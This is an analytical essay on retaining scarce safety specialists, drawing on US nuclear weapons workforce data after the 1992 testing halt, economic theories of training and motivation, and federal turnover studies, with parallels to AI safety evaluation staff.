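# Keeping scarce safety specialists when funding is unstable and their work is undervalued

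## The problem, and why a few departures can matter

Some technologies are so dangerous that someone has to keep judging whether they are safe, and for several of them only a few hundred or a few thousand people know how. Nuclear warheads are the oldest example and advanced artificial intelligence (AI) systems a recent one. These specialists can usually find other work, and they may take it if they expect their programme to close, think their leaders regard the job as unimportant, or find the daily conditions bad enough. Able newcomers may never apply for the same reasons. The United States government faced this risk in the 1990s, after it decided to keep its nuclear weapons but stop testing them.

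### Old warheads and no tests

The United States suspended underground nuclear tests in 1992. At about the same time, it stopped producing new warheads but kept its existing ones. The nuclear weapons complex (the laboratories, production plants and test site that design, build and maintain the weapons) was responsible for them. Its staff now had to vouch for ageing warheads that they could no longer detonate in tests.

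Confidence in the weapons had never come from nuclear tests alone. The United States tested the whole sequence for a ballistic missile, from launch to nuclear detonation, only once, when a submarine fired a Polaris missile in the Pacific in May 1962. Otherwise, as the Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise (1999) explained in its report to Congress, confidence depended on experts who weighed test results together with non-nuclear experiments and calculations. Still, a test could show that an expert was wrong, and it let new designers prove that their training had worked. Without tests, the United States had to rely more on the judgement of experienced people, supported by computer models and reviews by colleagues.

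According to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test*, the Lawrence Livermore laboratory held that nobody could be sure of ageing nuclear weapons without testing them. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer there, disagreed, arguing in a report for Congress that remanufacturing the weapons and relying on the judgement of experienced designers would be enough. His argument holds only while such designers are available.

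Congress created the commission in its defence legislation for 1997 and asked it for a plan to recruit and retain the scientists, engineers and technicians who could keep the stockpile safe and reliable without tests. Its eight members, led by the retired admiral Henry Chiles, worked on the study for about a year and toured the laboratories, plants and test site between June and August 1998. They met more than 1,000 workers in focus groups and surveyed several thousand. Funding seemed to have steadied, and the sites were hiring again after years of taking on very few people, so the commission did not find a crisis. But it could not conclude that the Department of Energy, which owned the complex, would keep the expertise.

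### Why people might leave, and what they leave

The commission's members heard that staff doubted the country would stay committed to nuclear deterrence, that their site would survive the next consolidation, and that their jobs would survive the next round of cuts. These are doubts about programme stability, which is how far staff can expect the work, its budget and its institution to continue. The commission thought the resulting image of a "sunset industry" hurt morale and recruitment.

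Retention may also depend on perceived mission importance, meaning how much staff believe that leaders and the wider society value their work. The Defense Science Board (2008), a committee of outside advisers to the US Secretary of Defense, found that some weapons staff thought their work was important but underappreciated. The board expected retention to depend heavily on how staff saw the national importance of the mission.

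The commission also expected retention to depend on how much of their time staff could spend on technical work, one of the working conditions that drew specific complaints. At Y-12, a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, with about 4,000 weapons staff, the commission found about 1,000 people working in obsolete buildings in poor to fair condition and another 150 in buildings the site planned to abandon. Elsewhere, new recruits waited so long for security clearances that managers gave them unclassified work, often unrelated to the job they had been hired to do.

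These causes are hard to separate in practice. When Congress cuts their budget, staff learn something about how long the money will last, and they may reasonably take the cut as a sign of how much Congress cares. They may see an unrepaired building the same way. The distinction still matters because the remedies differ. A speech about the national interest costs little but does not repair a roof, and a new laboratory does not assure staff that the programme will exist in ten years.

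Leaving can also mean leaving a post, an organisation or a field, and a retention figure for one is a poor guide to the others. If a warhead designer at Los Alamos moves to Livermore to design warheads there, her team and organisation lose her but the field does not. If she stays at Los Alamos and takes up climate modelling, the organisation keeps her, but the weapons team and the field lose her. If she joins a software company, all three lose her. Moves within a laboratory were common enough that the commission remarked on them. Experts had gone to other work under the same contractor, and nobody had plans to call them back, even when they still worked at the same site.

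The nearest counterparts in AI are safety and evaluation staff, the people who study, test or limit the dangers of AI systems. They try to find out, for instance, whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network, and whether the safeguards on it hold. They have three kinds of employer:

- companies that build the models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI;
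- government institutes, such as the UK's AI Security Institute;
- independent evaluators, many of them non-profits, such as METR.

A researcher who goes from a company to a government institute is a loss to the company only. One who stays at the company but switches from testing models to making them more capable is a loss to the safety field, though the company's staff list looks the same as before. Warhead designers had at most a couple of places in the country where they could practise their trade. AI evaluators have more, so a high departure rate at a single employer is weaker evidence of a shrinking field than it would have been at Los Alamos. (Departures from AI companies have drawn a good deal of attention, and this is one reason to read the counts carefully.)

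### What makes a specialist hard to replace

Critical skills are those that a programme cannot do without and cannot quickly hire or train. The commission's examples include weapon designers, machinists of materials found only in warheads, and test engineers who supervise the lowering of the explosive into its hole. A programme cannot hire such people already trained. Universities do not teach the specific science and engineering of nuclear weapons, as the Defense Science Board noted, and the work requires American citizenship and usually a high security clearance. The commission's survey asked staff whether anyone in their organisation, other than their boss or a colleague already doing similar work, could do their job if they took a long sabbatical, and 35% of those who answered said no. Staff may be biased about how hard they are to replace, and a close colleague might still have been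 able to step in. But the answers suggest that a team short of such specialists could not count on borrowing replacements from the rest of the site.

Part of the difficulty is tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by working beside someone experienced and that documents do not fully capture. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, drew on the history of weapons programmes and designers' recollections to argue that bomb design depends on it. They define it as knowledge that nobody has put into words, and perhaps nobody can, so it cannot pass from person to person by wholly impersonal means (quoted in Carrigan, 2007, *Learning to build the bomb*). It follows that if design work stops and no new generation learns it from the old, nuclear weapons will in a qualified sense have become uninvented, and anyone who wanted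 them again would have to reinvent part of the art, even with all the drawings.

Experts have a stake in how much tacit knowledge is thought to matter in their trade. Spinardi (1998), in *Nuclear Weapons Experts*, observes that the content and significance of tacit knowledge are always open to debate, and that the disagreements align with social interests. A laboratory seeking funding has reason to describe its staff as irreplaceable, though that description may also be accurate.

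The practical measure is time to competence, which is how long a new recruit needs before doing the work unsupervised. The commission reported wide agreement among people in the trade that weapon designers need five or more years of work beside experienced senior designers, but it cited no study to support this. It saw no need for a reserve of former staff for posts in which a newcomer becomes competent within months.

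The time it takes to become competent can also change. Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who had studied weapons scientists since 1987, found in *A Pedagogy of Diminishing Returns* that training became longer and more formal as the laboratories matured and lost their central experiment. Without that experiment, new scientists took longer to train.

### The arithmetic of experience

The departure rate is the share of staff who leave in a year, for any reason. A simple model shows how it combines with time to competence. Suppose that a team of constant size loses a share q of its people every year and fills each vacancy at once with a novice, and that a novice needs T years to become competent. A post then has a competent holder only if nobody has left it during the last T years. The chance that a given post keeps its holder for one year is 1 − q. The chance that it does so T years running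 is (1 − q) multiplied by itself T times:

share of posts held by people with at least T years' experience = (1 − q)^T

In a team of 25 warhead designers with T = 5, a departure rate of 4% means that one designer leaves each year, and the experienced share settles at 0.96^5, or about 82% (some 20 people). At 20%, five leave each year and the share settles at 0.8^5, or about 33% (eight people). Four more departures a year therefore leave the team with 12 fewer experienced designers. At the lower rate, each novice has four veterans to learn from, but at the higher rate, each veteran has about two novices to train while also doing the job that the other veterans used to share.

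A single bad year can also reduce experience for years, even if management fixes the cause within months. If five of the 25 leave in one year and the annual departure rate then returns to 4%, the experienced share falls from 82% to 68% and stays there for five years, until that year's recruits have learned the trade.

Much of this depends on T. Some AI work, such as running an established test on a new model, may take only one or two years to learn, though this is an assumption. Designing a test for a danger that nobody has measured may well take longer. The table gives the experienced share for several cases.

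| Departure rate | T = 1 year | T = 2 years | T = 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 96% | 92% | 82% |
| 10% | 90% | 81% | 59% |
| 20% | 80% | 64% | 33% |

A team that loses a fifth of its people every year but trains newcomers in one year ends up about as experienced as a weapons group that loses one in 25 every year and takes five years to train them. So a departure rate that would ruin a design laboratory could be tolerable in parts of AI evaluation, and anyone who applies the nuclear lesson there without accounting for training time will overstate it. But if training takes two years, a 20% departure rate leaves learners in more than a third of posts.

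The model assumes that everyone leaves at the same constant rate. If veterans leave faster than newcomers, because they retire or other employers bid for them, the experienced share is lower than the formula gives for the same overall rate, but if most of the leavers are recent hires, it is higher. The model also leaves out vacancies that stay open for months or permanently. Nor does it include employers hiring experienced people from one another, which helps the hiring team but not the field, because another team then has the gap. Finally, it treats T as independent of q, although a shortage of mentors probably lengthens training. The commission had a similar fear that once hiring picked up, the experienced staff might be too few, and too short of time, to teach the newcomers.

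### What different evidence can show

The formula takes the departure rate as given, so we can't use it to find out whether unstable funding, low perceived importance or bad conditions raise that rate, or by how much. No single kind of evidence is enough to answer those questions well.

Theory and experiments can isolate a cause. An experimenter can tell one group of workers that their task matters, tell another nothing, and compare what they do, but no one can vary the national commitment to deterrence this way. Experiments are also less realistic, because a subject's choice about a short task differs greatly from a specialist's decision about a career. Statistical studies of turnover follow people in real jobs, but those who are unhappy with their budget are often unhappy with their building too, so the effects are hard to separate.

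Surveys of specialists show what they worry about and whether they intend to stay. But surveys miss everyone who has already left, and people who intend to leave often stay.

Personnel records count the people who actually left, but they seldom give the reason, or give only the polite one. They also track departures from an employer rather than from a specialty, so they miss a designer who switches to climate modelling at the same lab and count as a loss one who moves from Los Alamos to Livermore to do the same work. A departure rate of 10% a year means little unless it is compared with the same site's rate in calmer times or with the rate at similar employers nearby over the same period.

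Case histories come closest to showing whether departures cause harm. They can trace how a group lost its experienced people, what their successors didn't know, and what then went wrong or took much longer. But investigators write them mostly after failures and rarely study programmes that lost as many specialists and still managed.

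## What theory, experiments and turnover statistics predict

A warhead designer may spend five years learning skills that only a couple of American laboratories will pay for. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how long the laboratories will need designers. Economists have had a way to analyse this choice since the early 1960s. Later theories of why people leave gave more weight to whether they could influence decisions, agreed with their employer's purpose, and could stay and complain. These theories give different predictions about who will leave first when a programme runs into trouble, and whether anyone will leave.

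### Training for a job that may disappear

Becker (1962), in *Investment in Human Capital*, distinguished general training, which is useful to many employers, from specific training, which makes a worker more productive at the organisation that provides it than anywhere else. In Becker's examples, a machinist trained by the army can go to a steel or aircraft firm, but the skills of astronauts, fighter pilots and "missile men" are worth much less outside the armed forces.

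An employer that pays for general training must then match the wage that others would offer the trained worker, so it never gets its money back. Trainees therefore bear the cost themselves, by accepting low pay while they learn. With specific training, both sides can lose. If the worker quits, the employer loses what it spent on her, and if it lays her off, she loses whatever pay she gave up in order to learn. Becker concluded that the two would share the cost and the later gains in the same proportion. If the employer takes a fraction a of the gains, the trainee's wage is

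W = MP − (1 − a)C

where C is the cost of the training and MP is the value of what she could have produced if she had simply worked. Afterwards she earns more than she could elsewhere, which gives her a reason to stay.

Neither side will invest much if it expects the arrangement to end soon. Suppose that a skill takes five years to learn and then earns a bonus in each of the next 25 years, as long as the programme survives. A trainee who is certain it will survive can expect all 25 years of bonus. If the programme has a 2% chance of closing in any year, she can expect about 17.6. At 10% she can expect about 4.9, slightly less than the time she spent training. If the skill took only one year to learn, she could still expect about 7.5 years of bonus at 10%. The rates are made up, but they show why doubts about a programme should most discourage people considering the skills that take longest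 to learn.

A specialist who has already trained, by contrast, cannot recover the years she spent learning, whether she stays or leaves. She also earns more than other employers would pay her, so a rival must offer a large raise to tempt her. Becker therefore expected workers with specific training to quit less often than others. An unstable programme should then lose its recruits before its veterans. Its departure rate could stay low for years while the staff aged and few newcomers chose to learn the narrowest skills. The formula (1 − q)^T would not capture this, because it rests on the assumption that a novice fills every vacancy at once.

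Some skills, such as carpentry or French law, are useful throughout a trade but not much beyond it. Becker expected trainees to pay for most of this training, because no employer could be sure of getting the return. He also expected people with these skills to change employers more readily than they left the trade. Warhead design is a skill of this kind, although the trade has very few employers.

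AI evaluation looks closer to general training, because people who can test a model often know a lot about building one. Becker's account of the armed forces may therefore be the better guide. The forces paid for much of their recruits' training in skills such as piloting and machine repair, then paid the people they had trained less than civilian employers did. Recruits signed up easily for skilled jobs, but the more useful their skills were in civilian life, the less often they re-enlisted. Well over 90% of American commercial airline pilots had received much of their training in the forces. An evaluator that trains people well and pays below the market should expect similar losses, even if its funding is secure.

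### Influence as part of the reward

The workers in Becker's theory care about pay, but many safety specialists presumably also care what happens to their judgements. In *Slackers and Zealots*, Gailmard and Patty (2007) used a game between a legislature and an official to model when officials with such concerns would make the effort to become experts.

The official serves for one period and may then stay for a second. Any policy can turn out differently from what its makers intended, and the official can learn by how much only by becoming an expert, at a cost c. The legislature sets the official's discretion, meaning how far the official may depart from a standard policy. In the second period the government pays a wage r, and another employer would pay a higher wage w. The legislature can't tell whether an official is a "zealot", who cares how policy turns out, or a "slacker", who cares only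 about money.

Slackers leave for the better wage, and since they will be gone they never bother to become experts. A zealot who has become an expert will want to stay if

V(expert) − V(novice) > (w − r) + zc

V(expert) is how much she values the policy she would make herself, with the wider discretion the legislature gives experts. V(novice) is how much she values the policy an uninformed successor would make. The term zc accounts for the possibility that the successor would also become an expert, where z is the chance that the successor is a zealot too. Influence can therefore substitute for pay, but only with staff who care about the outcome.

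Job security matters one step earlier, when the official decides whether to learn. Gailmard and Patty showed that the most effort a zealot will put into becoming an expert rises with her chance of keeping her job afterwards. In their model, an expert staff needs both security and influence, because a secure post without influence gives the zealot nothing in return for her effort, and influence that may end next year is not worth years of study.

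Gailmard and Patty's model implies that taking away experts' influence should drive them out even when pay and budgets stay the same. Influence is different from perceived mission importance, since a director can publicly praise a safety team and still overrule it every time. A zealot also has less reason to stay if she expects an equally committed successor, because she can take a better wage elsewhere and still see the work done. Staff who think nobody could replace them, as some in the weapons complex did, should then be the most reluctant to leave. Scarcity should therefore help keep specialists in their jobs, provided they have some say over the work.

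This arrangement gives the legislature less of the policy it wants, because its experts use their discretion to move results towards what they prefer. Gailmard and Patty concluded that a legislature in this position must choose between committed experts with their own views and no experts at all. That result depends partly on their assumptions that officials receive no bonus for expertise and disagree with the legislature at least a little. If officials and the legislature wanted exactly the same thing, the legislature could have experts without giving up anything. People who assess warheads may usually be close to that case, since almost everyone wants warheads to be safe, but they can still disagree with their government about how much evidence is enough.

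### When the mission changes

In the work of Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, the worker's reward comes from the success of a project she believes in, whether or not she controls it. Their examples of such people include doctors, researchers, judges and soldiers. The chance that the project succeeds equals the worker's effort e. If she values success at θ, and also receives a bonus b when the project succeeds, she chooses

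e = b + θ

An employer that values success at π does best to offer a bonus of (π − θ)/2 to a worker who has poor alternatives and values success at a lower amount, θ. People who share the mission work harder for less pay.

Suppose that π is 0.5 and θ is 0.3. The employer offers a bonus of 0.1, and the project has a 40% chance of success. New leaders then redirect the organisation, and θ falls to 0.1. If pay rules fix the bonus, the chance of success drops to 20%. If the employer can adjust it, the best bonus doubles to 0.2, but the chance of success is only 30%.

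When workers have good alternatives, the employer must match them, and the bonus has to rise by exactly as much as θ falls or the workers will leave. A change of mission should therefore cause more departures when other jobs are plentiful. Besley and Ghatak apply this reasoning to recent British history, arguing that Margaret Thatcher's government lowered motivation when it changed the mission of public services, but that high unemployment limited the consequences for pay. Once jobs were plentiful again in the 1990s, the public sector considered incentive schemes like those of private firms. Besley and Ghatak didn't test this interpretation, and the events also had other causes.

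They expect the damage to fade as people who like the new mission replace those who don't. That may be reasonable for teachers, because schools can hire them already trained. But when a newcomer needs five years of working beside a veteran, replacement takes at least that long and depends on veterans staying to teach people who may not share their view of the job.

Besley and Ghatak also considered donors who give only if an organisation changes its mission. They expected such conditions to demotivate staff, and conjectured that organisations funded by an endowment would on the whole be more productive. Most non-profits have no endowment, so their staff may have to worry both about whether the next grant will arrive and about what it will require.

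Their model deals with an organisation's mission, which is not quite the same as whether its leaders think the work matters. A laboratory's leaders can lose interest in the work without changing its stated mission. Staff might reasonably treat this neglect as a change of mission, and θ would then fall in the same way, but the model doesn't establish that they do.

### Leaving, objecting and putting up with it

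The economist Albert Hirschman described two responses to an organisation in decline, leaving ("exit") and staying to complain ("voice"). Loyalty makes people slower to leave and gives complaints more time to work. On this view, departures depend only partly on how bad conditions are. People who think managers will listen have a reason to stay and argue, so resignations may rise after managers stop listening, even if nothing else has got worse.

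Many federal employees who disagreed with President Reagan's policies stayed, and either spoke out and resisted or carried the policies out, according to research by Marissa Golden. *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) cites this research as a reason why a change of president might have no effect on departures. Departure rates can therefore be low even when many employees are discontented.

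### Experiments on useful and pointless tasks

Experiments support part of the link between meaning and effort. Adam Grant ran field experiments with fundraising callers and lifeguards, and found that they performed better or showed more dedication after learning how such work had helped other people. Dan Ariely, Emir Kamenica and Dražen Prelec paid people a falling rate to build Lego figures, and people stopped sooner if the experimenter took apart each finished figure in front of them. Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner hired online workers to label medical images. Workers told that they were marking tumour cells to help researchers were more likely to take the job than workers told nothing about its purpose, and they labelled more images. Workers told that their labels would be thrown away labelled about as many images as those told nothing, but less carefully.

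These results all concern effort, or willingness to do a small task, not whether people leave a career. They fit the equation e = b + θ, in which a worker who values the result does more for the same pay. But the experimenters changed what people knew about how their work would be used. A weapons designer already knows the purpose of her work but doubts whether anyone in charge still cares about it.

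### After a change of president

American presidential elections come closer to a test with real careers. A new president can change an agency's mission and cut its senior staff out of decisions, often without changing their pay or job protection. Bolton and colleagues used the records of about 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011 to see who left. They excluded political appointees, whom a new president replaces anyway. They adjusted for each employee's agency, occupation, age, education and length of service, and for unemployment in the state.

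Career senior executives, the roughly 7,000 permanent officials who work most closely with political appointees, left at a rate of 9.3% in a new president's first year and 7.7% in other years, a difference of about 110 people. Supervisors were only slightly more likely to leave in a first year than in other years. Professionals and managers just below the executives were slightly less likely to leave, perhaps because the vacancies above them improved their chances of promotion. This fits Gailmard and Patty's account, since the people with the most influence to lose reacted most.

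Departures were also higher in liberal agencies under Republican presidents and in conservative agencies under Democratic ones. This effect was strongest in the first three years of an administration and then disappeared, and among senior executives it later reversed. Bolton and colleagues suggest that appointees may have come to trust the remaining staff, or that the replacements got on better with the administration. The second explanation is the re-sorting that Besley and Ghatak expected.

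The table adds up the estimated effects for senior executives over three years.

| Circumstances | Share leaving within three years |
|---|---|
| High presidential priority, no new president, no political mismatch | 19.75% |
| The same, with a new president in one of the years | 21.16% |
| The same, with a political mismatch as well | 23.98% |
| The same, in an agency of low presidential priority | 25.85% |

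The last row is the closest measure of perceived mission importance in these records. Bolton and colleagues measured priority by how much of the president's annual State of the Union address dealt with the agency's field. Employees in fields the president talked about were less likely to leave. But as they note, agencies that get this attention often also get larger budgets, so the estimate can't separate the effect of being valued from that of funding.

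The availability of outside jobs mattered about as much as politics. When unemployment was five percentage points higher, the departure rate was 0.5 to 1.5 points lower in most groups of staff, while the first-year political effect on senior executives was 1.6 points. The records leave out the Defense Department and sensitive occupations, and anyone who disappears from them counts as a departure, whether they resigned or retired. Most nuclear weapons staff are also missing because they work for contractors.

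Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, reached a different conclusion about who stays. They matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations, so they knew the party affiliation of individual employees, whereas Bolton and colleagues had only a political score for each agency. The party mix of political appointees changed sharply with each new president. Among career staff, the share of Democrats hardly changed, and the share of Republicans fell slowly whichever party held the White House.

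The two findings conflict less than they seem to. An extra 110 departures among the most senior officials would barely change the party mix of the whole civil service. An agency could also lose more people than usual without any change in its party mix, if Democrats and Republicans both left or if the replacements had a similar mix to those who left. But the findings of Spenkuch and colleagues do make it unlikely that large numbers of ordinary civil servants resign because the other party has won.

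Spenkuch and colleagues also found that procurement officers who stayed did worse work when the other party held the White House. These officers choose suppliers and monitor government contracts, and outsiders can measure their results, which is unusual for officials. The records identified more than 15,000 of them, so the study could compare the same officer's contracts under presidents of each party. When the president was from the other party, cost overruns grew by about 1% of the initial contract value, or about 6% of the average overrun. The effect was concentrated in large, uncertain contracts, where the officer's effort probably matters most. Complex contracts were also more likely to run late.

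Officers' workloads, contract types and promotion prospects did not change enough to explain this. In a separate government survey, employees reported working harder and feeling more attached to their organisation's mission when their party was in power. Poor morale therefore seems the most likely explanation, though the survey does not cover the individual contracts. If safety specialists respond the same way, an employer could keep all of them and still get worse safety work, especially on complicated cases.

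### From ordinary staff to rare specialists

Much of this holds in ordinary workforces. People leave more readily when other jobs are available, and they put more effort into work they believe in. Officials who lose influence leave somewhat more often. Job insecurity probably increases departures too. Charlie Trevor and Anthony Nyberg found that companies that laid off a larger share of their staff had more voluntary turnover (departures that the employee chooses) afterwards, although people also have other reasons to leave a company in trouble.

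The measured effect of politics is modest, however. If a team of 25 needs five years to train a newcomer and has 17 experienced members, raising its three-year departure rate from 19.75% to 25.85%, the extremes in the table, would leave it with about 16 experienced members. Losing one person may matter a great deal if she was the only one who knew a particular test, but most teams would survive it. Political neglect would ruin a specialist group only if its members reacted far more strongly than senior federal executives did, or if the neglect lasted much longer than three years.

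Specialists could be either more or less likely to leave than executives. Becker's reasoning implies that narrow skills tie people to their jobs, so warhead designers should be less likely to leave than executives who can run many kinds of office. Gailmard and Patty's implies that people who chose the work for its influence are more likely to leave when they lose that influence. AI evaluators have broader skills than warhead designers, and many have strong views, so both arguments suggest that evaluators would leave sooner. None of these studies followed either group.

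Becker's prediction about newcomers is even harder to check. If doubts about a programme's future mainly keep people from learning the skills that take longest to learn, the people affected are those who never applied, or who joined but avoided the narrow specialties. Bolton and colleagues could count only people who had already taken a federal job.

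## What personnel records show

The number of contractor staff working on US nuclear weapons fell from 51,000 in 1992 to about 25,000 in 2000, and to about 20,000 by 2007, according to the Defense Science Board. Most of these jobs disappeared because the government had stopped making new warheads and wanted a smaller workforce, so the totals are a poor measure of retention. It is more useful to know who left, whether anyone replaced them, and whether departures were highest where staff had most reason to worry.

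Contractors run the sites for the government and employ nearly everyone there. Three of the eight sites are laboratories: Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico, and Lawrence Livermore in California. Four are plants. Kansas City makes electronic and mechanical parts, Pantex in Texas assembles and dismantles warheads, Savannah River in South Carolina handles tritium, and Y-12 in Tennessee makes other warhead components. The eighth is the Nevada Test Site.

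### Cutting staff without replacing them

The country lost less expertise in the 1990s than the drop in weapons jobs suggests. The Commission on Maintaining United States Nuclear Weapons Expertise noted that nearly 9,000 of the weapons jobs that disappeared or moved to other programmes were at three plants that gave up weapons work altogether. Elsewhere, some weapons staff transferred to environmental work without changing employer. From 1993 to 1998, employment in the weapons programme fell by 43%, but total employment at the eight surviving sites fell by only about a quarter, from 62,000 to 47,000.

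Few people seem to have quit. Excluding retirements and layoffs, about 2% of staff left Los Alamos and Livermore in 1998, and about 3% left Sandia, Kansas City and Y-12. Since 1993, total departures had averaged about 6% a year at the three laboratories and between 8% and 11% at Kansas City, Pantex and Y-12. Early retirements and layoffs, which managers were using to shrink the workforce, presumably account for most of the difference.

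Younger staff left at higher rates. Among people under 35, the 1998 rate was 8% at Sandia and Y-12 and 17.5% at Kansas City, which had few young workers and struggled to keep them. But it was below 4% at Los Alamos and Livermore, the laboratories that design the nuclear part of the warhead. The low rates there fit Becker's expectation that people with narrow skills stay in their jobs, although the figures cover everyone at each laboratory, including many with broader skills.

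The sites did more lasting damage when they almost stopped hiring. From 1993 to 1996, Los Alamos hired about 115 scientists and engineers into its weapons divisions, while more than 400 left those divisions. About 250 of them left the laboratory altogether, and the rest presumably moved to other work there. Over the same four years, Y-12 hired 60 people into its weapons programme and lost more than 1,200.

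By 1998 only three of Livermore's 56 weapon designers were under 35, and 22 were over 50. More than half of Y-12's machinists were over 50, and none was under 35. Both trades rely on newcomers working beside someone experienced for several years, but there were hardly any newcomers. Managers across the complex named 43 specialties in which skilled people had become worryingly scarce.

The departure rate doesn't show this kind of decline. When a site doesn't fill its vacancies, the share of experienced staff rises. In 1996, almost everyone in Y-12's weapons programme had been there more than four years. That would look excellent in the table of experienced shares, but it meant the plant was training almost nobody.

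Headcounts can also mislead, because the total can grow while specialists leave. The weapons workforce at Los Alamos grew by 13.5% between 1993 and 1998, partly because the laboratory took over production work from elsewhere in the weapons complex. Meanwhile, its weapons divisions were losing scientists and engineers far faster than they hired them.

Hiring is also the easiest thing for a manager to cut when money is short, since it requires no dismissals. A Sandia vice president told a congressional forum that budget problems had held hiring to fewer than 100 people that year, down from more than 400 the year before, according to an undated press report on the website of LASG, a campaign group. This is one official's account, given to the people who set the budget, but it shows how an unstable budget could reduce the supply of specialists even if no current staff chose to leave.

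### The auditors' case against alarm

The commission warned in 1999 that retirements would drain the complex of staff unless hiring recovered. After it reported, Congress created the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) within the Department of Energy to run the complex. *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2005), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which examines federal programmes for Congress, was much more positive. It concluded that the contractors' efforts to recruit and retain critically skilled staff had been "generally effective".

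The auditors collected each site's staffing data for 2000 to 2003, asked how the sites had compiled it, and interviewed 20 managers, including at least two at every site. They compared each site's workforce planning with a standard list of good practices. They also asked six outside organisations with similar staff, such as the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, what problems they faced.

At the end of the 2003 fiscal year, the sites had 10,186 posts that required critical skills, and only 2% had been vacant at any point in the year. The annual departure rate among critically skilled staff, including retirements, averaged 3.92%. The highest rate, 5.35%, was at the Nevada Test Site, where the Las Vegas building trade was competing for craft workers. GAO reported that training usually took two to three years, which gives an experienced share of about 90% under the earlier formula.

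The five sites with usable hiring figures had hired 2,122 critically skilled people and lost 1,094. Managers had deliberately hired more people than they lost, to make up for the lean years and to bring in successors before older staff retired. Nearly all of the 20 managers thought their site had the skilled staff it needed.

Los Alamos was not among the five. It had hired only 0.79 people into critical posts for each one who left, but it filled most of those posts from inside. In 2003 it filled 631 critical posts, 550 of them with people who already worked there. Livermore counted a post as critical only if its holder spent at least a quarter of their time on weapons work, which made it easier to cover a gap with someone from another programme.

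GAO's figures make it hard to claim that the complex was losing its specialists in the early 2000s, but they have some weaknesses. The contractors were assessing their own sites. They decided which posts were critical and supplied the data, and NNSA considered their progress on critical skills when setting their bonuses. The figures also date from just after the dot-com collapse, when technical staff had fewer attractive offers than in the late 1990s. Finally, a filled post doesn't show that the new holder can do everything the old one could.

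### Uneven losses across the sites

A few years later, the picture was much less even. The table compares the commission's figures for average annual departures in 1993–1998 with the Defense Science Board's figures for departures and hires in 2005–2007. The later figures cover only staff whom the sites classed as having essential skills, while the earlier ones cover a broader group, so small differences between the first two columns mean little.

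| Site | Departures, 1993–1998 | Departures, 2005–2007 | Hires, 2005–2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | 6.0% | 5.5% | 3.1% |
| Livermore | 6.2% | 2.9% | 2.2% |
| Sandia | 5.9% | 4.0% | 10.7% |
| Kansas City | 11.3% | 9.0% | 4.0% |
| Pantex | 8.1% | 1.8% | 2.8% |
| Y-12 | 7.9% | 4.1% | 7.4% |
| Nevada Test Site | 22.6% | 1.7% | 0.0% |

In its summary, the board named Sandia as the only site that hired more people than it lost, but its own figures show that Pantex and Y-12 did too. The board also reported that just under 1,000 people left the complex each year, while the sites hired about 600 essential staff. These two figures probably count different groups, since the rates for individual sites imply that well under 1,000 essential staff were leaving. The gap between them is therefore not good evidence of a steep decline.

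Kansas City hired 1.78 critically skilled people for every one who left from 2000 to 2003, but fewer than one for every two who left by 2005–2007. Its departure rate was the highest of the seven sites.

There are several possible explanations. Departures include retirements, and people may retire from jobs they enjoy. Kansas City was one of three sites where the board expected more than half of essential staff to be eligible to retire by 2012. Some people may also have resigned because they were unhappy there. Or the plant may have been shrinking on purpose, since the sites told the board that they were generally meeting their hiring targets. We can't tell which explanation is right because the figures do not separate retirements from resignations or record why anyone left.

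Los Alamos offers better evidence that uncertainty matters. *Panel Told of Brain Drain at Los Alamos* (Los Angeles Times, 2003) reports that University of California officials told a congressional subcommittee in May 2003 that doubts about the university's contract to run the laboratory were causing an exodus of scientists. The university had run the laboratory for six decades, and the government had just announced that it would let others bid when the contract expired in 2005. The university had an obvious interest in making this claim, but GAO also expected that some staff might retire early if a contractor from outside the university took over.

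In 2005–2007, Los Alamos lost 5.5% of its essential staff a year, while Livermore, the other laboratory that designs nuclear explosives, lost 2.9%. Livermore had a larger share of people who could retire, so age does not explain the gap. Los Alamos had also been through cases of fraud, theft and mismanagement, which may have driven people away or made managers more eager for some of them to leave. The gap is also modest. If designers need five years of experience to become competent, 75% of them would be competent at a loss rate of 5.5% a year, and 86% at 2.9%.

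### Staying past retirement age

The commission's forecast of hiring needs assumed that everyone over 50 would retire within 12 years. Many stayed much longer. In the late 1990s, 34% of the weapons workforce was over 50. By 2007, the share among essential staff was 40% at the laboratories and more than 45% at the plants. About 4,000 essential staff, or 30%, were already eligible to retire.

Even if everyone who left in 2005–2007 had been eligible to retire, no site would have lost more than 24% of its eligible staff in a year. At Livermore, more than 45% of essential staff could have retired, but only 2.9% left for any reason, so at least nine in ten of those eligible stayed each year.

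Some staff who retired late had stayed to train their successors, NNSA managers told GAO. But staying on is common among scientists and engineers generally. The Defense Science Board cited national data showing that half of those with doctorates were still working at 70. Others may have stayed because their skills were narrow, as Becker's theory predicts. So late retirement isn't good evidence that staff were happy with the programme, though it suggests that most could tolerate it.

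Late retirement gave the sites more time to train replacements. NNSA managers had expected the average age of critically skilled staff to start falling in 2006, as veterans began to leave. In 2007 the board found that the workforce was still ageing, and that both laboratories and plants had fewer people under 40 than the national pattern would suggest. The shortage of people in their thirties arose largely because the sites had not hired enough people in earlier years. Someone hired at 27 in 1995, for example, would have been 39 in 2007. Keeping older staff at work could make this shortage less visible without correcting it.

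### Half the staff are new

The United States then began to replace or refurbish most of its warheads, bombers, submarines and missiles at the same time, and NNSA's weapons budget was due to rise from $10 billion in 2019 to almost $16 billion in 2025. In *Is the National Nuclear Enterprise Workforce Postured to Modernize the Triad?*, Werber, Klotz and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, examined whether the government had the people to manage this work. They did the study for the Defense Department over 90 days in early 2021.

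They mainly covered the government's own scientists, engineers and programme managers, at NNSA and in the Air Force and Navy. They described an "age bathtub", with many people close to retirement, many with little experience, and too few in between. Early- and mid-career staff were leaving for faster promotion, sometimes in another part of the nuclear programme. They were leaving even though average morale had improved greatly since 2014.

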